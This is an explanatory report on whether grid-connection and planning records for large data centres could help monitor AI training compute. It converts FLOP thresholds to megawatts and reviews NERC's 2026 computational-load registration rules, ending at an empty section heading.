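# Grid connections and planning approvals as points for monitoring AI computing

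## What a large data centre needs before it can run

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. The largest ones draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Before a company can run one this large, it normally needs three things, all of which leave official records. The first is a grid connection ("interconnection" in the United States), which is the agreement and equipment through which a site draws electricity from the network. The second is planning approval, which is permission from a local or national authority to build on land or change its use, and includes US zoning decisions. The third is environmental permits, for example for the exhaust of backup generators.

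AI governance researchers are interested in grid and planning records because companies train the most capable AI models in large data centres. Officials wrote the grid and planning rules for other purposes, mainly to keep the electricity supply reliable, divide costs fairly and ensure orderly land use. Whether the records can also help with overseeing AI depends on what each office learns and when.

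### Training runs and computing power

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second. Hardware that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s completes 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, a little under twelve days.

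An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick among AI chips, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy it for about three centuries. Developers therefore split the work across tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must repeatedly pool their corrections to the model's weights, which requires very fast links, and this is a reason to put the chips in one building. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced. Its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts (MW), not counting networking, storage and cooling.

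Sastry and colleagues' case for governing AI through computing power begins with that appetite for hardware. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to an encryption algorithm, RSA. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and owners can keep other people from using them. Very few firms make the advanced ones. Large clusters also need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of power, and Sastry and colleagues mention in passing that building one involves complicated permitting and power allocation. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats the core of the argument in *AI Governance Day*, which treats energy-hungry specialised buildings as an indicator of computing activity.

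Rules built on this idea usually start from a compute threshold, an amount of computation or computing speed above which a rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them include figures and would forbid training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept the argument, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* they would mainly track chips through the supply chain rather than look for buildings. They point out that advances in distributed training may let many smaller data centres act as one, and that a government that wants to hide a site may succeed. They are worried about a well-resourced state cheating on a treaty. Grid and planning records are best suited to an easier case, a company that applies openly for power and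 permits in its own country.

### The parties

A large project involves up to eight kinds of party, though one company can fill several roles. Google, for instance, operates data centres, rents out computing power and trains its own models.

- The landowner sells or leases the site.
- The developer assembles land, permits and grid connection, and commissions the buildings. (An "AI developer" is a different party.)
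- The data-centre operator runs the finished building: power, cooling, security.
- The compute provider rents computing power to others, as cloud companies do.
- The AI developer trains models, on its own chips or on rented ones.
- The utility delivers the electricity and meters it. In some places one company owns the local wires and another the high-voltage lines.
- The grid operator keeps the wider network in balance. ERCOT does this for most of Texas, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) for Great Britain.
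- The planning authority, often a city, county or district council, decides what may stand on the land.

### One 100 MW project, from land to power

A hypothetical 100 MW data centre in the United States would have been rare not long ago. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres worldwide were above that size in 2023. A 100 MW data centre would also count as a "large load" almost anywhere, since grid rules apply that label to electricity users above a set size, often 20, 50 or 75 MW.

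The data centre developer begins with a land option, a paid right to buy the site later at an agreed price. The landowner learns the name of the company on the contract and perhaps the intended use, but an AI developer may not be involved yet. Developers in Britain want to connect data centres with more than 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030, compared with roughly 2.9 gigawatts in existence in 2025. ITPro's *The power challenges UK data centers face* quotes an energy economist who describes many of these projects as speculative and says some have only a land option, without even an informal understanding with a future user.

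The developer next applies for a grid connection, which creates the first official file on the project. The application states the proposed location, the size in megawatts, the voltage and the date on which the customer wants power, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the US energy non-profit RMI. Loads above about 20 MW usually connect to the high-voltage transmission system, so the utility passes the request to the owner of the transmission lines, who coordinates with the grid operator where the region has one. These bodies may know of the project well before the neighbours do. A 2025 Texas law, summarised by the Idaho National Laboratory (INL, 2025), also requires the developer to show that it controls the site and to disclose any parallel application to another Texas utility. The megawatts on the form are the connected load, which is the power a site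 is equipped or entitled to draw. The metered load, or the power the site actually draws, can be measured only once it is running and may be much lower.

Network studies follow, normally in three rounds. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and date. A system impact study simulates the grid with the new load attached and identifies which lines or substations need strengthening, and a facilities study produces construction drawings for that work. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) reports that one Midwestern transmission company expects planning and study to take 6 to 18 months. The engineers learn the type of load because they need to know how the equipment will behave electrically. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) gives a switch from data centre to hydrogen plant as an example of a change that may require a new study. The US grid-reliability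 term for demand from servers and other information technology equipment, "computational load", covers a bank's payment system as well as a cluster of AI chips.

If the developer still wants to go ahead, it signs a connection agreement, which sets the technical requirements and who builds and pays for what. It often also has to post a large financial security. The utility then knows which legal entity is backing the project and that somebody has put money at risk. That entity may be the developer, an operator or a cloud company, and its name may not reveal who will use the computers.

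The planning application describes the physical site to the local authority, including the position, floor area and height of the buildings, the noise and traffic they will create, and sometimes the water supply. Neighbours can usually read and contest it, so it is the first stage the public can follow in detail. RMI places permitting after the connection agreement, but many developers pursue the two in parallel. According to the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, Britain's energy regulator Ofgem and NESO are considering whether data centres should show progress on planning before they get a firm connection offer.

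A large data centre also needs environmental permits from a separate office, in the United States usually a state or local air agency. The site keeps many diesel or gas generators for power cuts, and the applicant has to declare their number, capacity and expected emissions. An outsider can use those figures to make a fair guess at the size of the site, but they contain no information about the chips.

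During construction, the utility builds its substation and lines while the developer builds the halls. If the Midwestern company has to extend a line, it allows at least 18 months and possibly 60. Building inspectors inspect the structure and wiring, and the makers of transformers, chillers and switchgear receive the equipment orders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' public statements and private documents among the possible ways to find undeclared AI sites. The chips tend to arrive late, when the halls are ready. The seller and buyer know how many chips there are, but building inspectors have no reason to count them.

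The site needs one more approval before energisation, when it first takes power. ERCOT checks, among other things, that the load appears in the computer model its control room uses, that the telemetry from the site works, and that the developer has filed an up-to-date schedule for increasing consumption. From then on, the utility and the grid operator can see from the metered load when the site is running and how much power it draws. The data-centre operator knows which customers hold which halls, and the AI developer knows that a training run has begun, but none of the steps so far requires either of them to tell an official.

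A project can also skip parts of this sequence. An economist told ITPro that some British sites, including old coal power stations, already have a grid connection that a data centre can take over. The records would then contain no application for a new connection.

### Two meanings of "colocation"

Colocation means renting space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. The operator may never touch the machines. A cloud company instead rents out machines that it owns. Both arrangements create multi-tenant sites, which are data centres used by several customers.

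US energy regulators use nearly the same word for something unrelated. Their "co-located load" is an electricity user placed at or next to a power plant. Kahrl and Frick prefer "paired load and generation", because a plant some distance away can also reduce what the grid has to supply, and they set out four versions:

- the plant and the data centre sit behind one meter;
- they share a connection point to the grid;
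- they have separate connection points in the same local area;
- they lie farther apart, within one zone that planners treat as a unit.

"Load sited with a power plant" is a clumsier term than "co-location", but it cannot be confused with the business of renting out data centre space. The closest version is on-site generation, in which a plant at the data centre supplies it directly, on the customer's side of the utility meter.

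Confusing the two arrangements matters because renting space obscures who is computing, while on-site generation obscures how much power the computers use. The utility's meter records only power drawn from the grid, and grid operators have historically had little ability to monitor power plants behind a customer's meter.

### Where, who and what

An overseer of AI computing would want to know where a site is, who uses it and what it is computing. Grid connection and planning records cover some of these points better than others. The location of a 100 MW project that follows the ordinary route appears in several of these records.

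The user of a data centre's chips is harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that catalogues AI hardware. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it had identified held only 15 per cent of the chips. More is therefore known about who owns the chips than about where they are. An owner such as a cloud company may also rent its chips to hundreds of customers, and the figures do not cover those customers.

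A connection file contains almost no information about the computation itself. A steady load of 10 MW shows up clearly in a utility's records, but aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 such mines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load does not identify it as AI. Even confirming that a site is an AI data centre does not show which models it hosts. Sastry and colleagues write that finding this out would require the owners to monitor how customers use the machines and report it, which would obviously reduce privacy.

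Proposed official lists are either site registers, which list facilities, or run registers, which list training runs. Grid and planning files could supply much of a site register, but the entries in a run register would have to come from AI developers or their compute providers.

### Seeing a site and stopping it

A point of visibility is a step at which a body learns something about a site. A point of control is a step at which a body can stop the project or shut down the site once it is running. Some of the steps above are both. A planning authority learns the layout and can refuse permission, and a grid operator learns the schedule and can withhold approval to energise the site. Their lawful grounds for refusal concern land use or network safety, so under current rules neither could refuse a site because it will be used to train a powerful model.

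The timing of these decisions also makes them awkward for monitoring. Most are made once, years before the first chip is switched on, whereas a training run lasts weeks or months and the building will host many of them over its life.

Once a data centre is energised, the obvious way to stop it is to cut its electricity. Since every chip in a facility depends on the same supply, Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown from a single point as the dependable last resort of an international agreement, though they assume the facility is already under inspection. There is a partial precedent in Texas, where the 2025 law requires large users to enable remote disconnection for use in grid emergencies. The same law requires them to disclose backup generation that can carry more than half their load, and a site with that much could keep computing for a while after the utility cut it off. In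 a multi-tenant site, disconnection would also stop every other customer's work along with the suspect training run.

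## What calculations show about megawatts and training runs

Grid rules use megawatts, whereas AI rules mostly use numbers of operations. To compare the two, an analyst has to work out how many chips a training run needs and how much power those chips draw. The arithmetic is simple, but it needs some figures that only the AI developer or the data-centre operator knows.

### The conversion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula for estimating the size of a training run from the hardware. Developers multiply the number of chips by the number of seconds they are used, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. One of the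 Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of chips that a run of a given size needs:

*chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)*

A second step gives the power of the site:

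*site power = chips × power per chip*

The power per chip has to include a share of the power used by everything else in the building. Epoch AI estimates that, at peak, the other parts of a server add 53 per cent to the power of the AI chips. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14 per cent to that total, and cooling and electrical losses add another 40 per cent. Compounded, these additions bring a site's power to about 2.44 times that of its AI chips. The figures come mainly from the specifications of one Nvidia system, the GB200, and real sites vary.

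An H100 itself draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the whole site's power is about 1.7 kilowatts (kW) at peak. In an estimate for xAI's Grok 4 model, Epoch AI assumes that average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak, which would be just under 1.3 kW per H100. The peak figure is better for interpreting the connected load on a grid application, and the average is better for interpreting the metered load. Scher and Thiergart use a slightly lower figure of 1.2 kW per H100, or about 6 MW for 5,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 kW.

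### Worked examples

The examples below are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. They are based on H100 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40 per cent utilisation and 1.3 kW of power per chip.

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip contributes 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer therefore needs about 161,000 chips, and the site draws 209 MW.

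The calculation can also start from a site's power supply and estimate how long a training run would take. A 50 MW supply can run about 38,500 chips, which together sustain 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 7.5 days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 75 days. A 10 MW site would need about 38 and 376 days for the same runs.

In these examples, a training run takes a fixed amount of energy, so halving the power doubles the time. On H100s, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and 10²⁶ about 90 GWh. Someone who knew a site's total electricity use could estimate the most computation it might have done without knowing the number of chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose this conversion in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* as a way to detect forbidden training. They warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations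 and that the conversion needs more research.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. These estimates do not test the 1.3 kW figure, because Epoch calculated the energy from the same overheads and from xAI's public statements, which are often vague. A meter reading from a declared training run would be a much better test.

Newer hardware does more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the computing power of the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100s, and the power capacity of the largest sites at close to a gigawatt. If Colossus 2 has a full gigawatt, that is about 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent, including all overheads, compared with 1.7 kW at peak for an actual H100. At that lower rate, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 107 MW.

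Axios reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which by one estimate provide about half of all AI computing power, deliver up to 50 times more performance per watt than the H100's generation. The Colossus 2 figures imply a much smaller gain of about two and a half times. The calculations here use the smaller gain because a figure of "up to 50 times" can be used in the formula only if the task and number format are known.

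### Grid thresholds beside AI thresholds

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). US laws on frontier AI use 10²⁶ FLOP. Recent frontier training runs are also roughly that size, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). The table shows how long a site would take to reach each figure if it did nothing else. The lower three rows are the usual grid thresholds, and the 10 MW row represents a site below them.

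| Site power | 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s | 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP at 0.67 kW | 10²⁶ FLOP at 0.67 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 38 days | 376 days | 19 days | 193 days |
| 20 MW | 19 days | 188 days | 10 days | 96 days |
| 50 MW | 7.5 days | 75 days | 3.9 days | 39 days |
| 75 MW | 5.0 days | 50 days | 2.6 days | 26 days |

None of the three grid thresholds is a good match for 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre just below 20 MW could pass that figure in under three weeks on H100s, and no large-load rule would apply to it. The match with 10²⁶ FLOP is better, because a site below 20 MW would need more than six months on H100s, a long wait in a competitive market. Newer hardware would cut that to about three months, and a site just below 50 MW could use it to finish a run of this size in less than six weeks.

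Some proposals for international agreements limit computing speed as well as total computation. Speed limits are easier to compare with megawatts because the conversion doesn't depend on utilisation or duration. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If these limits refer to peak speed, they correspond to about 13 MW and 130 MW of H100s, one below the grid thresholds and one above. The same two proposals would require licences from 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 0.13 MW and 1.3 MW. A third would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which need about 21 kW, too little for grid rules on large loads to help.

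### The size of the error

A developer estimating its own training run knows how many chips it used and for how long. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. An outsider who starts from megawatts has to guess most of the inputs, and each guess changes the estimate a lot. The next table varies one assumption at a time for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

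| Assumption changed | Power needed |
|---|---|
| None (40% utilisation, 90 days, 1.3 kW) | 209 MW |
| Utilisation 30% | 279 MW |
| Utilisation 50% | 167 MW |
| Duration 60 days | 313 MW |
| Duration 180 days | 104 MW |
| Duration one year | 52 MW |
| H100 at peak power, 1.7 kW | 273 MW |
| Newer hardware, 0.67 kW | 107 MW |

The errors also multiply. The run needs about 547 MW with 30 per cent utilisation, 60 days and 1.7 kW, but only 43 MW with 50 per cent, 180 days and 0.67 kW. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of nearly thirteen.

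The duration of a training run is the hardest of these to guess from a grid file. A developer that accepts a long run can use a small site, but the model may be out of date by the time it is finished. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a model of this trade-off. It includes the view that a year is a rough upper limit while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. A state that wanted to hide a training run might accept a longer one than a company would.

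Number format is a further source of error. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and the EU's Joint Research Centre notes that each halving typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the format. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore reach a legal threshold in about half the time with no change in its electricity supply. At least for the step from 32 to 16 bits, the extra operations are also useful for training, since the Joint Research Centre finds that the longer format makes a model only marginally better for the same number of operations.

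Estimates disagree even with good information about the hardware. The Joint Research Centre compared two kinds of estimate for 23 models, one based on chips and time and the other on the operations the model's design requires, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is small next to the thirteenfold range above. This suggests that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the chips and the duration, which grid files don't normally include.

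### How a fixed megawatt threshold drifts

A site that stays under a fixed megawatt threshold can run larger training runs every year, because chips keep becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a slower rate of 40 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's more recent overview, *AI energy use*, also uses roughly 40 per cent.

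A 50 MW site full of H100s can do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, a new site built five years later with the same power supply could do about 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. If it improves by 60 per cent a year, the new site could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷. To keep a 50 MW threshold tied to the same amount of computing, officials would have to lower it to about 9 MW in the first case and below 5 MW in the second.

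Lowering the threshold would bring in many sites that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW, and that over 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to non-AI computing. Both estimates are at least two years old, so the AI share is probably higher now, but an office that lowered its threshold from 50 MW to 5 MW would still have to sort through many banks and web hosts.

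Better algorithms also reduce the power needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation required falls about threefold each year. If chips also become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the power required would fall about fourfold a year. At those rates, a model that needs a 50 MW site this year would need about 12 MW next year.

Computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train one has roughly doubled each year. The leading companies' sites would therefore continue to exceed a fixed threshold of 50 MW, by a widening margin. But a training run that only a leading company could manage a few years ago soon fits in a site below the threshold, so the threshold could miss other developers. This matters if a rule is meant to cover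 every model above a fixed level of ability, but not if it is meant to cover only the most capable models of the day.

### Capacity and use

The calculations give the most training a site could do, which may be far more than it actually does. The hypothetical 100 MW data centre, filled with H100s, could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or a hundred of 10²⁵. It could also spend the year answering chatbot questions and train no models.

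Even an AI developer's own research cluster is used mostly for work other than final training runs. Ostrovsky presents estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai in which the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. Most of the rest goes on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Much of that work would not count towards a legal threshold, because the Commission lets developers leave out evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research. They must still include the computation used to generate any private synthetic data they train on, even the samples they discard. Dividing a site's annual electricity use by the energy per operation would therefore overstate the computation that counts towards the threshold, perhaps several times over.

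An upper limit is still useful for ruling sites out, provided that the analyst makes generous assumptions about how much computing a site can do. Baseline figures could wrongly rule out a 10 MW site for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. On those figures, it can do only 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, but with newer hardware, 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶. Even on the generous assumptions, a 1 MW site working alone would fall short of 10²⁶ after a year, so an inspector could leave it out for the time being.

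### Training spread over several sites

An AI developer can also divide a training run among data centres. In one common approach, each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites combine their results at intervals. Combining them less often reduces the traffic between sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres.

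A company that runs out of power at one location has an ordinary commercial reason to split a training run across several sites. Ostrovsky notes that frontier training could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can generate. Epoch AI has outlined a training run of that size across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. The sites would average more than 800 MW each, so a per-site threshold would still cover all of them.

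The threshold fails when the sites are small. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and a load of about 6 MW, well below the lowest of the three grid thresholds. On the baseline assumptions, one site alone would need about 580 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. All 20 together would need 29 days, or 38 if splitting the work made it 30 per cent slower. Scher and Thiergart expect a state trying to evade a treaty to accept a slowdown of about that size.

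A rule could instead be based on the total megawatts of all the sites that one AI developer uses. Grid files alone would not be enough to calculate that total, because different utilities hold them and the files may not name the developer.

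## What grid-connection records show

A connection file is the set of documents that a utility and a grid operator build up about one electricity user, from the first application to the tests before energisation. Engineers use it to decide whether the network can carry the new load, so most entries are about electrical equipment.

### The contents of a connection file

Forms differ between utilities, but a file on a large data centre usually contains most of the entries below.

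| Entry | What an overseer could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the site will be | It may be one of several candidate sites |
| Applicant | The legal entity behind the request | This is often a project company, not the AI developer |
| Megawatts requested | An upper limit on the number of chips | Applicants often ask for more than they build |
| Ramp schedule | When each block of power will be needed | Construction and chip deliveries slip |
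| Load type | Whether the site is a data centre, a factory or something else | AI and other computing usually share a category |
| Backup generation | How much of the site could run without the grid | It is unrelated to what the computers do |
| Electrical models | How the equipment reacts to disturbances | They describe power supplies and cooling, not software |

The ramp schedule is useful for AI oversight because it helps show when a site could have enough power for a given run. Suppose a developer requests 60 MW for the first year of a 300 MW project, 150 MW for the second and the full amount for the third. At 1.7 kW per chip, the site could power about 35,000 H100s in the first year, 88,000 in the second and 176,000 in the third. The run calculated earlier, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, needs about 161,000 H100s, so the site could not do it alone on those chips before the third year. With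 newer hardware it could do so sooner.

Planners use the electrical models in simulations. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) lists three kinds of study that planners would have to carry out for a new site. Steady-state studies calculate power flows in normal operation, short-circuit studies calculate the currents during a fault, and dynamics studies simulate the seconds after a disturbance, when equipment may disconnect or restart. The applicant therefore has to describe its power supplies, protection settings and cooling in some detail. Two data centres with the same electrical equipment could have nearly identical electrical models even if one trains AI models and the other hosts websites.

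The utility holds the application and the agreement, and the transmission owner and grid operator hold the studies. They generally treat the customer's details as commercially confidential and may also withhold network data for security reasons, so the public tends to see totals. In August 2026, Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, published peak figures for clusters of data centres, including 4,248 MW for Loudoun County and 2,186 MW for Prince William County, but did not break them down by site. An AI regulator would probably need the customers' consent or a new legal power to get the files themselves.

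Even the bodies that supervise the grid lack a complete list of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability rules for the US grid. To estimate how much data-centre load a new rule would cover, it combined the responses to its own alerts with data from a private company, Aterio (Brinckman, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*). It estimated 41,827 MW of active load and another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027.

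### Why queues overstate what companies will build

A connection queue is a list of requests. Developers have good reason to apply early, in several places, and for more power than they are sure to need, because they may wait a year or more for a study and an application costs little compared with a data centre.

Suppose a developer wants one 100 MW data centre and has not yet chosen between three locations. It applies to three utilities and asks each for 150 MW, to leave room for expansion. Each utility sees one plausible request and may not know about the other two. Together the requests add 450 MW to the queues, enough at peak for about 265,000 H100s. If the developer builds a single 100 MW site, it will have enough power for about 59,000.

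Duplicate requests like these come from a real project, but a speculative applicant may have no customer and hope to sell the site, with its place in the queue, to a company that has one. Both kinds of request slow down the serious ones, because engineers have to study each new load on the assumption that the loads ahead of it will be built. In a November 2026 filing, PJM, the grid operator for Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast, named speculative requests and duplicated studies among the problems it wanted to fix, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

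The usual remedy is to make applicants commit money sooner. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's review of proposals by six US grid operators, finds that applicants would have to put up more cash and credit earlier and would remain liable if they delayed, shrank or abandoned a project. This should remove some of the weakest requests, but it won't stop a rich company from filing duplicates if the deposits are small compared with the value of getting power a year earlier.

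For AI oversight, the stage a project has reached matters more than the size stated in its application. An application is a reason to watch a location, and a signed agreement backed by a large financial security is good evidence that somebody intends to build. A list of sites already taking power removes the doubt about whether a project will be built, and US grid bodies began to create such lists in 2026.

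### The event of 22 July 2026

Their reason was that data centres had started to disconnect from the grid in large groups. The largest case in PJM's history began at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when part of a 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled free of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings.

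The protection equipment worked as designed and cut off the fault within about a twentieth of a second. It then automatically reconnected the line several times, in case the fault had been temporary, and cut it off again each time. Many data centres switch to backup power when they detect abnormal voltage. Within half a minute of the first fault, 2,970 MW had left the grid.

This loss of load pushed the voltage up. Other data centres reacted to the high voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW left the grid. Load across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, nearly 4 per cent. The two waves add up to somewhat more than this fall of 3,779 MW, and the preliminary accounts do not explain the difference. Generation now exceeded load, so the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and the data centres returned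 within half an hour.

PJM reported no serious damage to reliability, but the event was larger than two similar ones in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, which involved about 1,500 MW each. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, said that data centres were "too sensitive" to voltage and should not disconnect after a fault cleared normally, according to the American Public Power Association. Engineers call the ability to stay connected through such a disturbance "ride-through".

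The utility's meters were also a poor guide to computing during the event. For up to half an hour, the grid's load figures left out close to 4 GW of computing equipment, most of which was presumably still running on backup power.

The grid bodies' response dealt with voltage settings, simulation models and fault recorders. They wanted to know which sites might disconnect and under what conditions, and this aim determined most of what the new registers would contain.

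### How NERC's register took shape

NERC's standards have long applied to companies that run power plants and transmission lines. Electricity users mostly entered NERC's work as an input to calculations, as National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) explains. The legal basis for extending the standards to users already existed. Federal rules require each "user, owner and operator" of the bulk power system to register as NERC's procedures prescribe, according to Henry and Quigley (2026) in *Texas RE Update*. A data centre that owns qualifying generators or high-voltage lines may already have to register for that equipment, but NERC had no registration category for the computers.

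NERC proposed creating a "Computational Load Entity" on 1 April 2026. The first draft would have applied to loads of at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kV and containing more than 1 MW of information technology load, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC accepted comments until 15 May.

On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made the timetable compulsory in an order called *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). FERC regulates interstate electricity transmission and oversees NERC. NERC had already planned to act by the end of the year, but the commissioners wanted more certainty than a voluntary schedule offered. They directed NERC to file its first standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026, and they expected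 the registration criteria by the same date. A work plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027.

The commissioners relied on earlier disturbances that NERC had documented, and their reasons concerned only grid reliability, not oversight of AI models. In remarks quoted in POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, presented the order as a way to pursue "winning the AI race" without endangering the electricity supply.

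On 19 August NERC (2026) posted a revised draft that replaced the single category with two, Computational Load Owner for the entity that owns and maintains a site and Computational Load Operator for the entity that operates it. Registration would start at 50 MW of connected load and 100 kV. The draft adds together the load at a site's connection points, so a site could not avoid registration by dividing its supply among them.

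NERC posted its first three standards for these companies on the same day, and the industry voted on them from 9 to 18 September. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) describes a letter in which NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, cited the Virginia event and urged company heads to help pass the package on the first vote. The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, with the thresholds still at 50 MW and 100 kV. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) noted that NERC's board and federal regulators had yet to approve them.

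NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). In August, Brinckman estimated that FERC would approve the proposal in the first quarter of 2027. Data centres do not have to register in the new categories until FERC approves it, and FERC may still ask for changes.

### What registrants would disclose

The August drafts would create three streams of information, which Meier summarises.

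- **Planning data.** Owners would supply the settings that determine when a site disconnects, how it rides through a disturbance and how it recovers. They would also state the amount or percentage of information technology equipment and its "expected use(s) or behavior(s)". They would have to document that the electrical model matches the installed equipment.
- **Operating data.** Grid operators would specify what they need for real-time monitoring and short-term planning, and owners and operators would have to provide it. Owners would also have to follow the grid operator's instructions.
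- **Disturbance records.** Recorders at the site would capture the operation of circuit breakers and the electrical conditions at its main transformer during a fault. Whoever is responsible for the recorders would hand over the data on request.

The entry on expected uses comes closest to a question about AI. The definition of a computational load site lists "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery" beside ordinary software services and cryptocurrency mining, so a planner could ask an owner to choose among them. But the drafts leave the details of the data requirements to regional planners, who want to predict electrical behaviour. An answer such as "AI and cloud services, rapid changes in load" might be enough for them. The word "or" may even let an owner describe the equipment's behaviour without naming its use.

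Owners would have to update the planning data at least every 13 months and after certain changes to the site. Updates this frequent are enough for network planning, but four 90-day training runs could start and finish between two routine updates. Regional planners decide which changes must be reported, so a switch from chatbot services to training on the same chips might not qualify.

Modelling data would go to the planners responsible for the local network, and operating data to the companies that run it. Henry and Quigley point out that NERC's register exists to identify the companies that must comply with its standards. It would list a building's owner and operator, but a tenant with its own computers inside might not appear.

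An AI regulator could still use such a register as a starting point. It would list in one place the companies responsible for large computing sites, information now scattered across many utilities, and a company that gave false answers would breach mandatory federal standards. But NERC's authority is limited to reliability. It could justify asking about a site's expected use, which helps engineers predict how the load will behave, but would find it hard to justify asking how many FLOP a training run uses.

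### What the higher threshold leaves out

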